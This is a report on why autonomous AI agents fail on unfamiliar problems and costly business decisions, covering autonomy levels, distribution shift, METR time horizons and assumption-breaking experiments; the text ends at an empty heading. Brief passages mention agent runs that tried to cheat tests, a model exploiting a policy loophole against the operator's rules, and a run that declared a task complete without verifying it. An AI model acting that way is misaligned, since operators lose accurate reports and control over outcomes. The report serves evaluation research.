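# Risks of Autonomous AI Agents on Novel Problems and Complex Business Decisions

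## What makes a problem novel or a decision complex for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, a database or a payment system, and reading the results. Companies use agents for programming, customer service and office work. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) cites a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from mid-2025 in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Some of the work companies give agents differs from anything the developers trained or tested them on, and some involves decisions where a mistake is expensive.

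Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to handle its supplier contracts. The agent reads delivery records, compares prices, reorders parts and drafts renewals, and it does this well for two years. Then the only supplier of a metal casting misses three deliveries in a row and is insolvent a week later.

### Agents, harnesses and autonomy

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a usage study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, in which an agent breaks a high-level goal into parts, acts, observes the results, revises its plan and repeats until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition, while people check on it far less often than it acts. The risk depends on the gap between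 those checks. When a model recommends a replacement supplier and then waits, a person can catch a mistake before anyone acts on it, but an agent that takes forty steps before anyone looks can make a mistake at step three and base the other thirty-seven on it.

The model alone cannot do any of this, because it only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, does the rest. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) gives four conditions for one: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools that let the model perceive and change something outside itself; management of the context, the limited text the model works from; and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows instructions. Without the loop, the system answers once and stops, and without the control, nobody can tell whether it did what it reports. According to *Natural-Language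 Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness also determines where the agent stores its records, how it recovers from failures and when it may stop. If the contract agent's harness passes on delivery records but not the legal department's inbox, even a more capable model would not receive the insolvency notice.

A test result applies to a model and its harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states explicitly. Changing either one makes the old result weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* also warns that a harness's assumptions about a model's weaknesses become outdated as models improve. Its example is context resets, which engineers added because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up its work too early as its context filled.

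An agent's autonomy is separate from its ability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and names five levels after the role left to the user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the same five levels and traces them to an older ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles.

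| Level | User's role | When the casting supplier fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The buyer runs the search for a replacement, and the agent looks up contract clauses on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Buyer and agent share a plan and divide the work, and the buyer can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks the buyer about preferences such as speed against price |
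| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses and negotiates, and stops only when it meets a blocker or needs sign-off on a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | The agent signs and pays, and the buyer can read the log or switch everything off |

An agent's level of autonomy is separate from its capability, since a very capable agent can work at level 1 and a weak one can run unattended at level 5. Access is a third factor. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government regulator, uses the term action-space for the systems an agent can reach and whether it can only read them or also change them. A level 4 agent with signing rights can do more damage than a level 5 agent with read-only access to the contracts, because it can bind the company rather than just produce a bad memo.

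Level 4 has a weakness when the work is unfamiliar, because someone has to decide beforehand which actions need approval. Feng and colleagues admit that it may be hard to identify consequential actions reliably. One of IMDA's examples is requiring approval for payments above a set amount. That rule is sensible in a normal month, but without any approval it would let an agent pay a $20,000 deposit to a supplier about to go under, because the amount is ordinary even though the circumstances are unusual.

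An agent's level of autonomy can also change without anyone deliberately choosing it. Staufer and colleagues documented 30 widely used agents and found that, on business platforms, people building an agent work with it at levels 1 to 2, but the finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5, triggered by events such as a new email or a database change. In HubSpot's Breeze, actions require approval by default, but agents with automatic triggers can run in the background without it. A manager who watches an agent behave well during set-up is therefore seeing it under closer supervision than it will have once it goes live.

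### Distribution shift and novelty

A distribution is the set of situations an agent encountered in training or testing, along with how often each occurred. Distribution shift is any difference between that distribution and what the agent encounters in use. The situations themselves may be new, as when the contract agent handles its first insolvency. The shift can also be only in how often they occur. If one in a thousand test cases involved an insolvency and a recession raises that to one in twenty, the distribution has shifted even though each case looks familiar.

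Plenty of shifts do no damage at all. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, show this with CartPole, a standard simulation in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They measure two things. Dissimilarity is, roughly, how far the controller's predictions miss when it moves from the world it knows to a changed one. Regret is the loss from the action taken minus the loss from the best action available:

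regret = loss(action taken) − loss(best action)

The controller's predictions became less accurate as the actual pushing force moved further from the assumed value. Despite these errors, it kept the pole up just as well as before over a reasonable range of forces. It failed only when a push was too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it threw the pole over at once.

For judging risk, then, it is more useful to define novelty by what the agent's strategy depends on, because "different from before" is too wide. The US defence research agency DARPA took this approach in its SAIL-ON programme, which defined novelty as situations that violate assumptions in an agent's model of the world, as *NovPhy* (2023) reports. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a procedure for testing agents that work through a computer's command line. The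 procedure starts with a successful run and lists the assumptions it relied on that the task's instruction never guaranteed. It then changes the environment to make one of those assumptions false, while keeping the instruction and the test of success the same. In the paper's simplest example, a folder becomes read-only, so an agent that planned to save its output there has to find another way, while one that planned to save elsewhere is unaffected.

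Singh and colleagues sort the assumptions into four kinds, and the failing supplier can break all of them:

- **Perception**, or what the agent expects to observe. The supplier database still lists the firm as active, because nobody has updated it.
- **Control**, or how the agent can act. The supplier's ordering portal goes offline.
- **Constraints**, or what the agent may do. Finance freezes payments to the supplier.
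- **Dynamics**, or how the world responds. For two years a deposit led to a delivery. Now it may lead to a place in a queue of creditors.

When a deposit no longer leads to a delivery, the payment still produces a normal receipt, whereas an offline portal produces an error message. In a small case of the same kind, Singh and colleagues changed the text encoding of some log files so that ordinary searches returned zero matches. In one run, an agent built on GPT-5.5 noticed that the zeros looked suspicious, repeated the search, and then wrongly reported that the words were absent.

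*A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) defines novelty by changes to the environment alone, rather than relative to the agent, because agents can't be compared on the "same" novelty unless their past experience is identical. This concern is reasonable, but it has less force in practice for current language models. Singh and colleagues derived their changes from GPT-5.5's strategies, then tested them on other models as well. Across their three test sets, between 90.7% and 99.0% of runs encountered the changed component, and at most 2.7% succeeded by bypassing it. Different models rely on much the same assumptions, which makes comparison possible but is slightly worrying for anyone hoping that a second model will catch what the first one missed.

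A more serious limitation for business purposes is that Singh and colleagues keep the goal fixed and discard any change that makes the task unsolvable. Real disruptions can make a task unsolvable or its goal wrong. There may be no foundry that can deliver the casting by Friday, and "renew at the best price" may have stopped being the right goal when the supplier went out of business.

### What makes a decision complex

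Novelty and complexity are independent. The read-only folder is a novel problem but a simple one, while an annual budget is complex but not novel, because the company has prepared one before. The supplier's collapse is both novel and complex, and its complexity comes from five features.

The agent has only partial information. In Boult and colleagues' framework, an agent observes the world only through its sensors and data feeds, so it can't distinguish between world states that differ only in ways these don't capture. For example, a firm might miss three deliveries because of a transport strike or because it is running out of cash. The agent can't tell which by reasoning more about the same delivery records, but it might find out from a credit report or a phone call.

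Feedback comes late. Suppose the agent orders replacement castings from a new foundry. The parts arrive, and the system marks the task complete. If the metal is slightly too brittle, the company learns of it from warranty claims nine months later, by which time the agent may have placed six more orders because the first seemed successful.

The aims conflict. Production wants castings this week, finance wants to keep cash, and the legal department wants to avoid breaching the old contract, which may still be in force. No instruction specifies how to weigh a day of stopped production against a month of legal exposure. Even in a controlled test, it can be unclear whose aims count. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy on a simulated flight-booking task. The test scored this as a failure, and an airline might well have judged it one too, but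 Anthropic considered the solution better for the customer.

Unlike an answer to an exam question, a business decision can change the options for the next one. If the agent secures the castings by committing to a minimum volume for two years, it uses up money and bargaining power needed for the next decision. If a rescuer then buys the old supplier next month, the company cannot simply go back.

Some steps cannot be undone, such as sending a termination notice or paying an insolvent firm. Others are easier to reverse: the agent can delete a draft, and it can perhaps cancel an order within a day for a small fee. IMDA lists reversibility, along with the scope of an agent's actions and its autonomy, among the main factors that determine risk. A mistaken step also tends to become more expensive to undo the longer the mistake goes unnoticed, so late feedback makes irreversibility worse.

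### Error, failure, harm and risk

An error is a step that is wrong given the information available, such as reading a 90-day notice period as 30 days. A failure is a task that ends without meeting its success criterion. Harm is loss or damage to somebody.

Error, failure and harm don't always occur together. If a rule in the harness checks the notice period against the contract and blocks the letter, the agent has made an error but hasn't failed. If the agent finds no replacement but the warehouse holds six weeks of castings, it has failed but so far caused no harm. If it secures the parts on time and within budget but sends the company's confidential drawings to a competitor, it has completed its task and still caused harm. An agent can also fail without making an error because, as Boult and colleagues note, the best decision on limited data can still turn out badly. A company that judges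 its agent purely by results will therefore sometimes punish a sound decision and reward a reckless one. A single result is also weak evidence for or against an agent, because the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next.

An agent's report is a poor guide to any of the three. Anthropic distinguishes the record of a run from its outcome. The record may end with the agent stating that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For the contract agent, the outcome is whether the castings reach the dock.

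Autonomy lets errors cause harm more directly. Syed and colleagues point out that people can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, whereas an agent with access to a financial account may turn the same mistake into an action that is difficult to reverse. They use their own judgement to rate the severity of failures by the scope of the harm, its reversibility, the agent's autonomy at that moment, and how easily someone could detect the problem beforehand. These criteria mix severity with likelihood, because autonomy and detectability mostly affect how likely an error is to get through, not how much harm it then causes.

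Keeping the two apart gives the usual definition of risk, probability times severity, summed over everything that could go wrong:

risk = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + …

where p is the chance of each bad outcome and s its cost. The sum is useful for comparing options, but it hides something. Suppose that on each decision the contract agent has a 2% chance of causing a $500 late fee, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of signing something that costs $1 million. Each contributes exactly $10 of expected loss. Over 10,000 decisions the late fees come to about $100,000, spread over some 200 small incidents that the company can see and budget for. The large loss probably never happens. There is a chance of about 9.5% that it happens at least once, and a firm with $600,000 in the bank does not survive it. A trial of 500 decisions would turn up around ten late fees and would miss the million-dollar mistake 99.5% of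 the time.

Even that arithmetic holds only if the decisions are independent of each other. One recession can bankrupt several suppliers in the same month, and one agent may have applied the same mistaken assumption to all of them. Rare, severe losses therefore need separate attention, even when the average result is good. In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026, a model classified only 0.8% of actions, or about 8,000, as irreversible. Most of these were presumably minor (Anthropic's example is an email to a customer), but the percentage doesn't identify the ones that were not, and Anthropic cautions that such averages can obscure the riskiest deployments.

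AI systems have proved mathematical statements that had been open for decades, with no earlier solution to copy. Replacing a bankrupt supplier looks easy by comparison, and ordinary purchasing departments do it every year. This raises the question of why unfamiliar business work should still be risky for AI agents.

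## Theory: why errors grow with unfamiliar conditions and longer tasks

Much of the theory of agent failure concerns how long errors go unnoticed. A proof checker rejects a wrong step in a mathematical proof within seconds, while a wrong step in replacing a supplier may stay hidden for months. The rest of the theory concerns average test scores, which can be very high even when an agent handles some kinds of case very badly.

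### What a test average leaves out

Let P_test(x) be the share of test cases that are of type x, P_use(x) the share of such cases in real use, and loss(x) the agent's average loss on them. Then:

expected loss in testing = sum over all x of P_test(x) × loss(x)

expected loss in use = sum over all x of P_use(x) × loss(x)

The agent is the same in both lines and so is its loss on each type of case. Only the weights differ.

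Suppose the contract agent fails on 0.5% of ordinary renewals and 40% of supplier insolvencies. If one test case in a thousand is an insolvency, the agent fails on 0.54% of test cases. If a recession raises the share of insolvencies to one in twenty, it fails on 2.5% of real cases, nearly five times as often.

The company doesn't know the 40% figure and can't work it out from the average. An agent that handled every insolvency correctly would fail 0.50% of the test, and one that handled none correctly would fail 0.60%. On 1,000 test cases, that is about five failures against six, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. A random test of that size also has a 37% chance of containing no insolvencies. After the recession, the same two agents would fail 0.5% and 5.5% of the time.

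If the company has tested enough cases of each type, it can recalculate the average with the new weights. For a type that never appeared in the test there is nothing to recalculate, and the company is simply hoping that the new cases resemble the old ones in the ways that matter. The most that a shift in frequencies can add to the expected loss is:

increase in expected loss ≤ D × (largest loss − smallest loss)

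where D is the share of cases that would have to change type to turn the test distribution into the one in use. In the example D is 0.049. If the worst the agent can do is incur a $500 late fee, the recession adds at most $24.50 per decision. If it can sign a contract that loses $1 million, the limit is $49,000 per decision. The real increase would usually be far smaller, but the formula shows why a good average gives little protection when the agent can cause very large losses.

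Researchers can't derive the 40% from theory, so they run controlled experiments that measure the adaptation gap. This gap is the success rate on a familiar task minus the success rate on the same task after a novel change.

### How an agent gets itself into unfamiliar situations

An agent can also create a distribution shift through its own mistakes. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert's actions. For example, it might learn to drive from recordings of a good driver. The driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain almost no examples of a car at the edge of the road. If the program drifts there, it has almost nothing to copy, so it is likely to make another mistake and drift further.

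Suppose a task has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the program departs from the expert's action with average probability ε in the situations the expert meets. Ross and Bagnell proved that

expected cost of the program ≤ expected cost of the expert + ε × T²

The square comes from adding up the damage. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the chance that the first one comes at any given step is at most ε. In the worst case, the program is lost from then on and pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step. A mistake at step 1 therefore costs T, a mistake at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on, which gives

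ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2

If the mistakes cluster at the start of the task, the total extra loss can approach the full ε × T². If every step instead has the same 0.1% error rate, the extra loss is at most 0.055 for a 10-step task and 5.05 for a 100-step task, so making the task ten times longer raises the maximum loss about 92-fold.

This is a worst case, which assumes that the program learns only from the expert's situations and never recovers from a mistake. Many mistakes are harmless or take a few steps to fix. If each one adds only a limited loss, total loss grows in proportion to T instead of T².

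Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). The program performs the task itself, the expert labels each situation it reached with the right action, and the program trains on those labels as well. After several rounds, ε describes the program's error rate in its own situations, including the ones its mistakes led to. The bound on the extra cost then becomes roughly

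u × ε × T

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task, assuming the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can just steer back into the lane, u is small. If the wrong action was to pay a deposit to an insolvent firm, even an expert can't get the money back. In the worst case u is as large as T, and the square returns. Training on its own runs teaches an agent to recover from mistakes, but only where recovery is possible.

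Language models first learn to imitate text. Developers then train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets a reward for success. Current agents have therefore trained on many of their own mistakes, so the 2010 bound doesn't apply to them directly. But reinforcement learning requires a way to tell success from failure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. For example, a casting that cracks nine months after delivery is hard to turn into a training signal. Reinforcement learning therefore probably helps least with the decisions where companies need it most.

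### Success over many steps

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent and one wrong step ruins the task, then its chance of completing n steps is

success = pⁿ

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, its chance of completing the whole task falls below one half at 69 steps. Over 50 steps, a 1% error rate per step gives a 60% chance of success, and a 5% error rate gives 8%.

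Real agents also notice some of their errors and repair them. If e is the error rate per step and r is the share of errors that the agent catches and repairs in time, then

success = (1 − e × (1 − r))ⁿ

| Error rate per step | Share of errors repaired | Success over 50 steps | Success over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 5% | half | 28% | 0.6% |
| 5% | four fifths | 60% | 13% |
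| 1% | none | 60% | 13% |
| 5% | 19 in 20 | 88% | 61% |
| 1% | four fifths | 90% | 67% |

An agent with a 5% error rate that repairs four fifths of its errors does as well as one with a 1% error rate that repairs none. A less accurate agent that checks its work can therefore match a more accurate one that doesn't, and beat it if it repairs enough of its errors.

Unfamiliar conditions can raise the error rate and lower the repair rate at the same time. Suppose, with invented rates, that on ordinary renewals the contract agent makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs 80% of them, for 90% success over 50 steps. If a supplier's insolvency triples the error rate, success falls to 74%. If the error rate stays at 1% but the agent repairs only 40% of its errors, success also falls to 74%. If both happen, it falls to 40%. There is good reason to expect the repair rate to fall, because some new conditions,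 such as the insolvency, trigger no error message.

The formula doesn't account for steps that don't matter to the result, which a real agent can get wrong and still succeed. It also doesn't account for errors that cluster, for example when one misread clause leads to ten wrong steps. At the same average error rate, clustering puts the errors in fewer tasks, so more tasks succeed than the formula predicts. Clustering also makes some checks less useful than they look, because several copies of a model voting on a step can all share the same mistaken assumption.

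### METR's time horizon

Nobody can count the steps in most real tasks, so METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures length by human time instead. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has each model attempt the same tasks several times, and fits a curve to the results:

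success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon follows from the same curve:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 50% horizon can be much longer than the 80% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, they were about 12 hours and a little over one hour. A manager who gives Opus 4.6 a 12-hour task is therefore accepting about a 50% chance of failure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that there is no 99% figure because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

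The horizon isn't how long an agent can run unattended. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed on several times faster than people do. METR would also count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task.

In the original paper, horizons doubled about every seven months. METR published new results in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that cites The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

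The exact estimates are much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, because METR had almost run out of tasks hard enough for it. In a March 2026 technical note, METR found that removing the publicly available tasks reduced the model's 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. In the same note, METR describes how models' occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change made its record strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. Some of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons therefore comes from the way the curve is fitted.

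The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, found that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Even if the times were exact, a minute of human work wouldn't be a constant unit of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

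For a business, the biggest limit of METR's results is the kind of task they cover. The standard tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human times are those of a skilled person new to the project. The contract agent's work depends on two years of dealings with a supplier, other people's conflicting aims, and results that no computer can score. The November update added some tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports.

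Data from real work suggests the same. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates of horizons at 80% success with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam extrapolated them from models' general benchmark scores, so the exact multiples are unreliable. But even if the multiples are several times too large, software horizons do not reliably predict how agents will perform on office work.

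### Whether the risk of failure changes during a task

METR's curve also seems to contain information about when agents fail. This is measured by the hazard rate, the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far. If the hazard rate falls as a task goes on, a manager can watch the beginning closely and the rest less closely.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the hazard is constant. Each extra minute of human work would then carry the same risk, and an agent would have a half-life, like a radioactive atom:

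success on a task of length t = (1/2)^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also predicts horizons at other success rates, including some that METR doesn't measure. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about a seventieth and the 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 10 minutes and 99.9% reliable only on those of about one minute.

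Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early data roughly as well as METR's own, using one adjustable number instead of two. He suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours, which is higher than a constant hazard predicts. This could mean that people are better at correcting mistakes, or the result could just come from pooling data from people of different ability.

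In February 2026 Ord changed his mind and concluded that agents' hazard rates probably decline as a task goes on, after Fergus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull. Its shape parameter is 1 if the hazard is constant, below 1 if it falls and above 1 if it rises. Hamilton estimated the parameter at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people.

This conclusion has a problem, which Ord had mentioned in a footnote to his first paper. Imagine 50 easy tasks with a 1% chance of failure at each step and 50 hard tasks with a 10% chance. At the first step, the average hazard is 5.5%. After 20 steps, most of the hard tasks have failed, so the remaining tasks are mainly easy and the average hazard is about 2.2%. After 40 steps, it is about 1.2%. The average hazard falls by more than three quarters even though the hazard within each task stays constant.

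METR's results look like such a mixture. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the problem is general. Suppose each task has a hidden difficulty Z, which doesn't depend on its length, and the hazard within every task follows a Weibull shape k:

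success on a task of length t = e^(−Z × (t/s)^k)

where s sets the time scale. METR sees only the average over all values of Z. Zhao shows that some distribution of Z reproduces METR's curve exactly whenever k is at least β, and that none does when k is smaller. The curve therefore gives a minimum for k and no maximum. If β is 0.6, the hazard within tasks could be falling, constant or rising. If β is above 1, it must be rising. No value of β can rule out a rising hazard, however much data METR collects.

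Zhao calculates that β is 1 or less exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 met this condition on METR's standard fit, so its curve is compatible with all three patterns. For such a model, the evidence for a declining hazard shows, at best, that some tasks are harder than others.

Running the same task twice gives more information. Two successes in a row on a task have probability

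e^(−2Z × (t/s)^k)

which is also the chance of a single success on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. Comparing the rate of double successes with the rate of single ones therefore reveals k. If the hazard is constant, the two curves are a factor of 2 apart in task length. If k is 2, the factor is only about 1.4.

When Zhao applied this to METR's public data, none of the main analyses showed a declining hazard. Some suggested a rising hazard, including those for the five strongest models in the older data. But the newer data gave weaker support, and the rise disappeared for all ten of the strongest models when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. It would therefore be premature to conclude that hazards rise instead of falling.

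Even the repeated runs can't show how the hazard changes within a task unless the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao proves that results recorded only at the end of tasks are usually not enough to tell whether this is true, and tests it directly with experiments.

The experiments used chains of simple arithmetic. The model gets a starting number and two lists, and at each step it multiplies the previous result by a number from one list and adds a number from the other. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 100 such chains, each in a 24-step version and a 48-step version with the same first 24 steps. The model attempted each version eight times. Adding later steps made it less accurate on the first 24. It got them right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48.

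The same effect appeared in three further experiments, including one on the larger open model gpt-oss-20b. In that experiment, success on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps.

Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists in the prompt, not from the request for more answers. The longer lists added only 144 tokens (the word fragments that models read), a tiny amount by current standards. On gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half of the effect. The risk of error at each step also rose within the longer runs. If the second half of a 48-step chain were no riskier than the first, the chance of completing all 48 steps would be at least the square of the chance of completing 24. In the first experiment, the chance of completing all 48 was about 50 percentage points below that square.

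These results come from two small models on one artificial task, without tools, and a frontier agent might handle far longer inputs before the same thing happened. Still, they suggest that a longer task can raise an agent's error rate per step, as well as adding more steps. An agent that reads one supplier contract correctly may misread the same contract when it is the first of forty in a batch.

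Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct result of step 24. Its error rate returned to about the level of a short task. This method requires knowing the correct result of step 24. A computer can supply that in arithmetic, but in the supplier case a person may have to confirm that the old contract has ended before the agent signs a new one.

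## Experiments that change the agent's environment

To test how an agent adapts when its usual strategy stops working, researchers change the environment of a task it can already do and run the task again. Choosing the change is hard because an arbitrary one may leave the agent's strategy unaffected or make the task impossible, and neither outcome shows whether the agent can adapt. Some experimenters reword instructions or make tools fail. Singh and colleagues instead built a program, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), that identifies what a successful run relied on and removes it.

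### How AGNI breaks an assumption

GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, does the thinking at every stage. One of the tasks is to start a server that keeps records of machine-learning models, train a small model on random data, and register it with the server. AGNI turns an ordinary task like this into a changed one in six steps:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the task eight times. If it never succeeds, AGNI drops the task, because no change could make the score any worse.
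2. GPT-5.5 reads the attempts, along with a reference solution, and lists the assumptions behind them. In the server task, the runs assumed that nohup, a standard command for keeping a program running in the background, would work.
3. For each relevant kind of assumption, GPT-5.5 proposes five changes. AGNI discards duplicates, changes that would be hard to build and changes that would make little difference.
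4. GPT-5.5 builds the changed environment and writes a new reference solution for it. In the server task, it added a script that intercepts nohup and refuses to launch the server. Starting the server without nohup still works.
5. AGNI runs both reference solutions in the changed environment. The new one has to pass, which shows that the task is solvable, and the old one has to fail.
6. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times and has to succeed at least once. It then reads these runs step by step, and AGNI rejects the change if any successful run got through without adapting, or if any run tried to cheat the test.

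The agent under test gets the original instruction, with no mention of the change.

Singh and colleagues tested agents on 345 pairs of command-line tasks drawn from three collections. Each pair has an ordinary task and a changed version of it. GPT-5.5 devised the changes and graded how plausible each one was. It put 72% in the top two of five grades, which stand for recognisable changes in real systems and well-known failures. This is weak evidence that the changes are realistic, because GPT-5.5 was grading its own work.

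### How far success fell

Each of seven models attempted both versions of every task five times, using the same harness. The table gives success rates on the ordinary tasks, then on the changed ones.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% → 74.5% | 93.2% → 71.7% | 88.8% → 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% → 61.9% | 65.0% → 39.5% | 75.9% → 46.6% |
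| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% → 74.7% | 83.6% → 58.3% | 73.8% → 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% → 74.2% | 70.2% → 49.3% | 66.0% → 54.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% → 29.4% | 52.7% → 17.6% | 28.0% → 13.3% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% → 35.5% | 48.3% → 16.6% | 40.0% → 16.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% → 23.6% | 32.4% → 10.3% | 21.1% → 6.9% |
| Average | 84.1% → 53.4% | 63.6% → 37.6% | 56.2% → 39.8% |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks in all three collections. The average gap looks smallest on Terminal-Bench 2, partly because a model that already failed a task could not do worse on the changed version. As a share of the original success rates, the drops were 37%, 41% and 29%.

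Scores on ordinary tasks poorly predicted which model would adapt better. GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the ordinary Endless Terminals tasks but trailed both by more than 12 points on the changed ones. The same reversal happened on Terminal-Bench 2. The paper's other example, Grok-4.20 overtaking GPT-OSS-120B, is less convincing because it doesn't recur on TB-Lite. Still, a company that picks an agent by its ordinary test score could choose the one that adapts worse.

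These success rates cover only cases where something broke the agent's plan, and they don't show how often that happens. If it happens rarely, an overall average will hide the problem, just as a test with few insolvencies does.

More reasoning before each action helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini's score on the changed Endless Terminals tasks rose from 41.5% at low reasoning effort to 61.9% at high effort. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and scored about four points lower at high effort.

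Telling the agent about the change helped every model. Singh and colleagues ran another version of the Endless Terminals tasks in which the instruction described the change but not how to deal with it. This recovered 71.7% of the adaptation gap on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. It is also one of the easiest remedies. If finance has frozen payments to a supplier, for example, someone can add that to the contract agent's instructions. But this only works for changes that somebody knows about. Even with the description, more than a quarter of the gap remained on average, because some changes are hard to work around even when the agent knows what they are.

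### Where adaptation broke down

An agent can fail to adapt because it doesn't notice the change, doesn't find the cause, or doesn't find another way to do the task. GPT-5.5 graded the runs on the changed Endless Terminals tasks by how far each one got through these steps. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 noticed that something was wrong equally often, in about 80% of runs. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of runs and got past the obstacle in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20.

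In the server task, two runs of GPT-5.4-mini hit the same "Operation not permitted" error. One read the log, identified nohup as the obstacle, started the server without it and passed all three tests. The other kept trying launch commands that used nohup and failed all three. This kind of repetition was common among the weaker models. Grok-4.20 repeated a failed approach in 40.7% of its runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5.

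Finding the cause of a problem also seems to matter more than finding a way around it. Grok-4.20 completed the task 64% of the time when it diagnosed the problem before changing its method, but only 20% of the time when it changed its method without a diagnosis. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 96% and 68%. Some of this difference may come from the tasks, since problems that are hard to diagnose are probably also harder to fix.

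Other changes caused no visible error until the agent checked for one. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to build a login service and package it as a single program. A hidden setting pointed the program to a database script that didn't exist, so the program built normally but crashed on launch. One run launched the program, read the error, fixed the connection and passed all ten tests. Another run confirmed that the program file existed, declared the task complete and failed all ten.

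### Useful information that agents ignored

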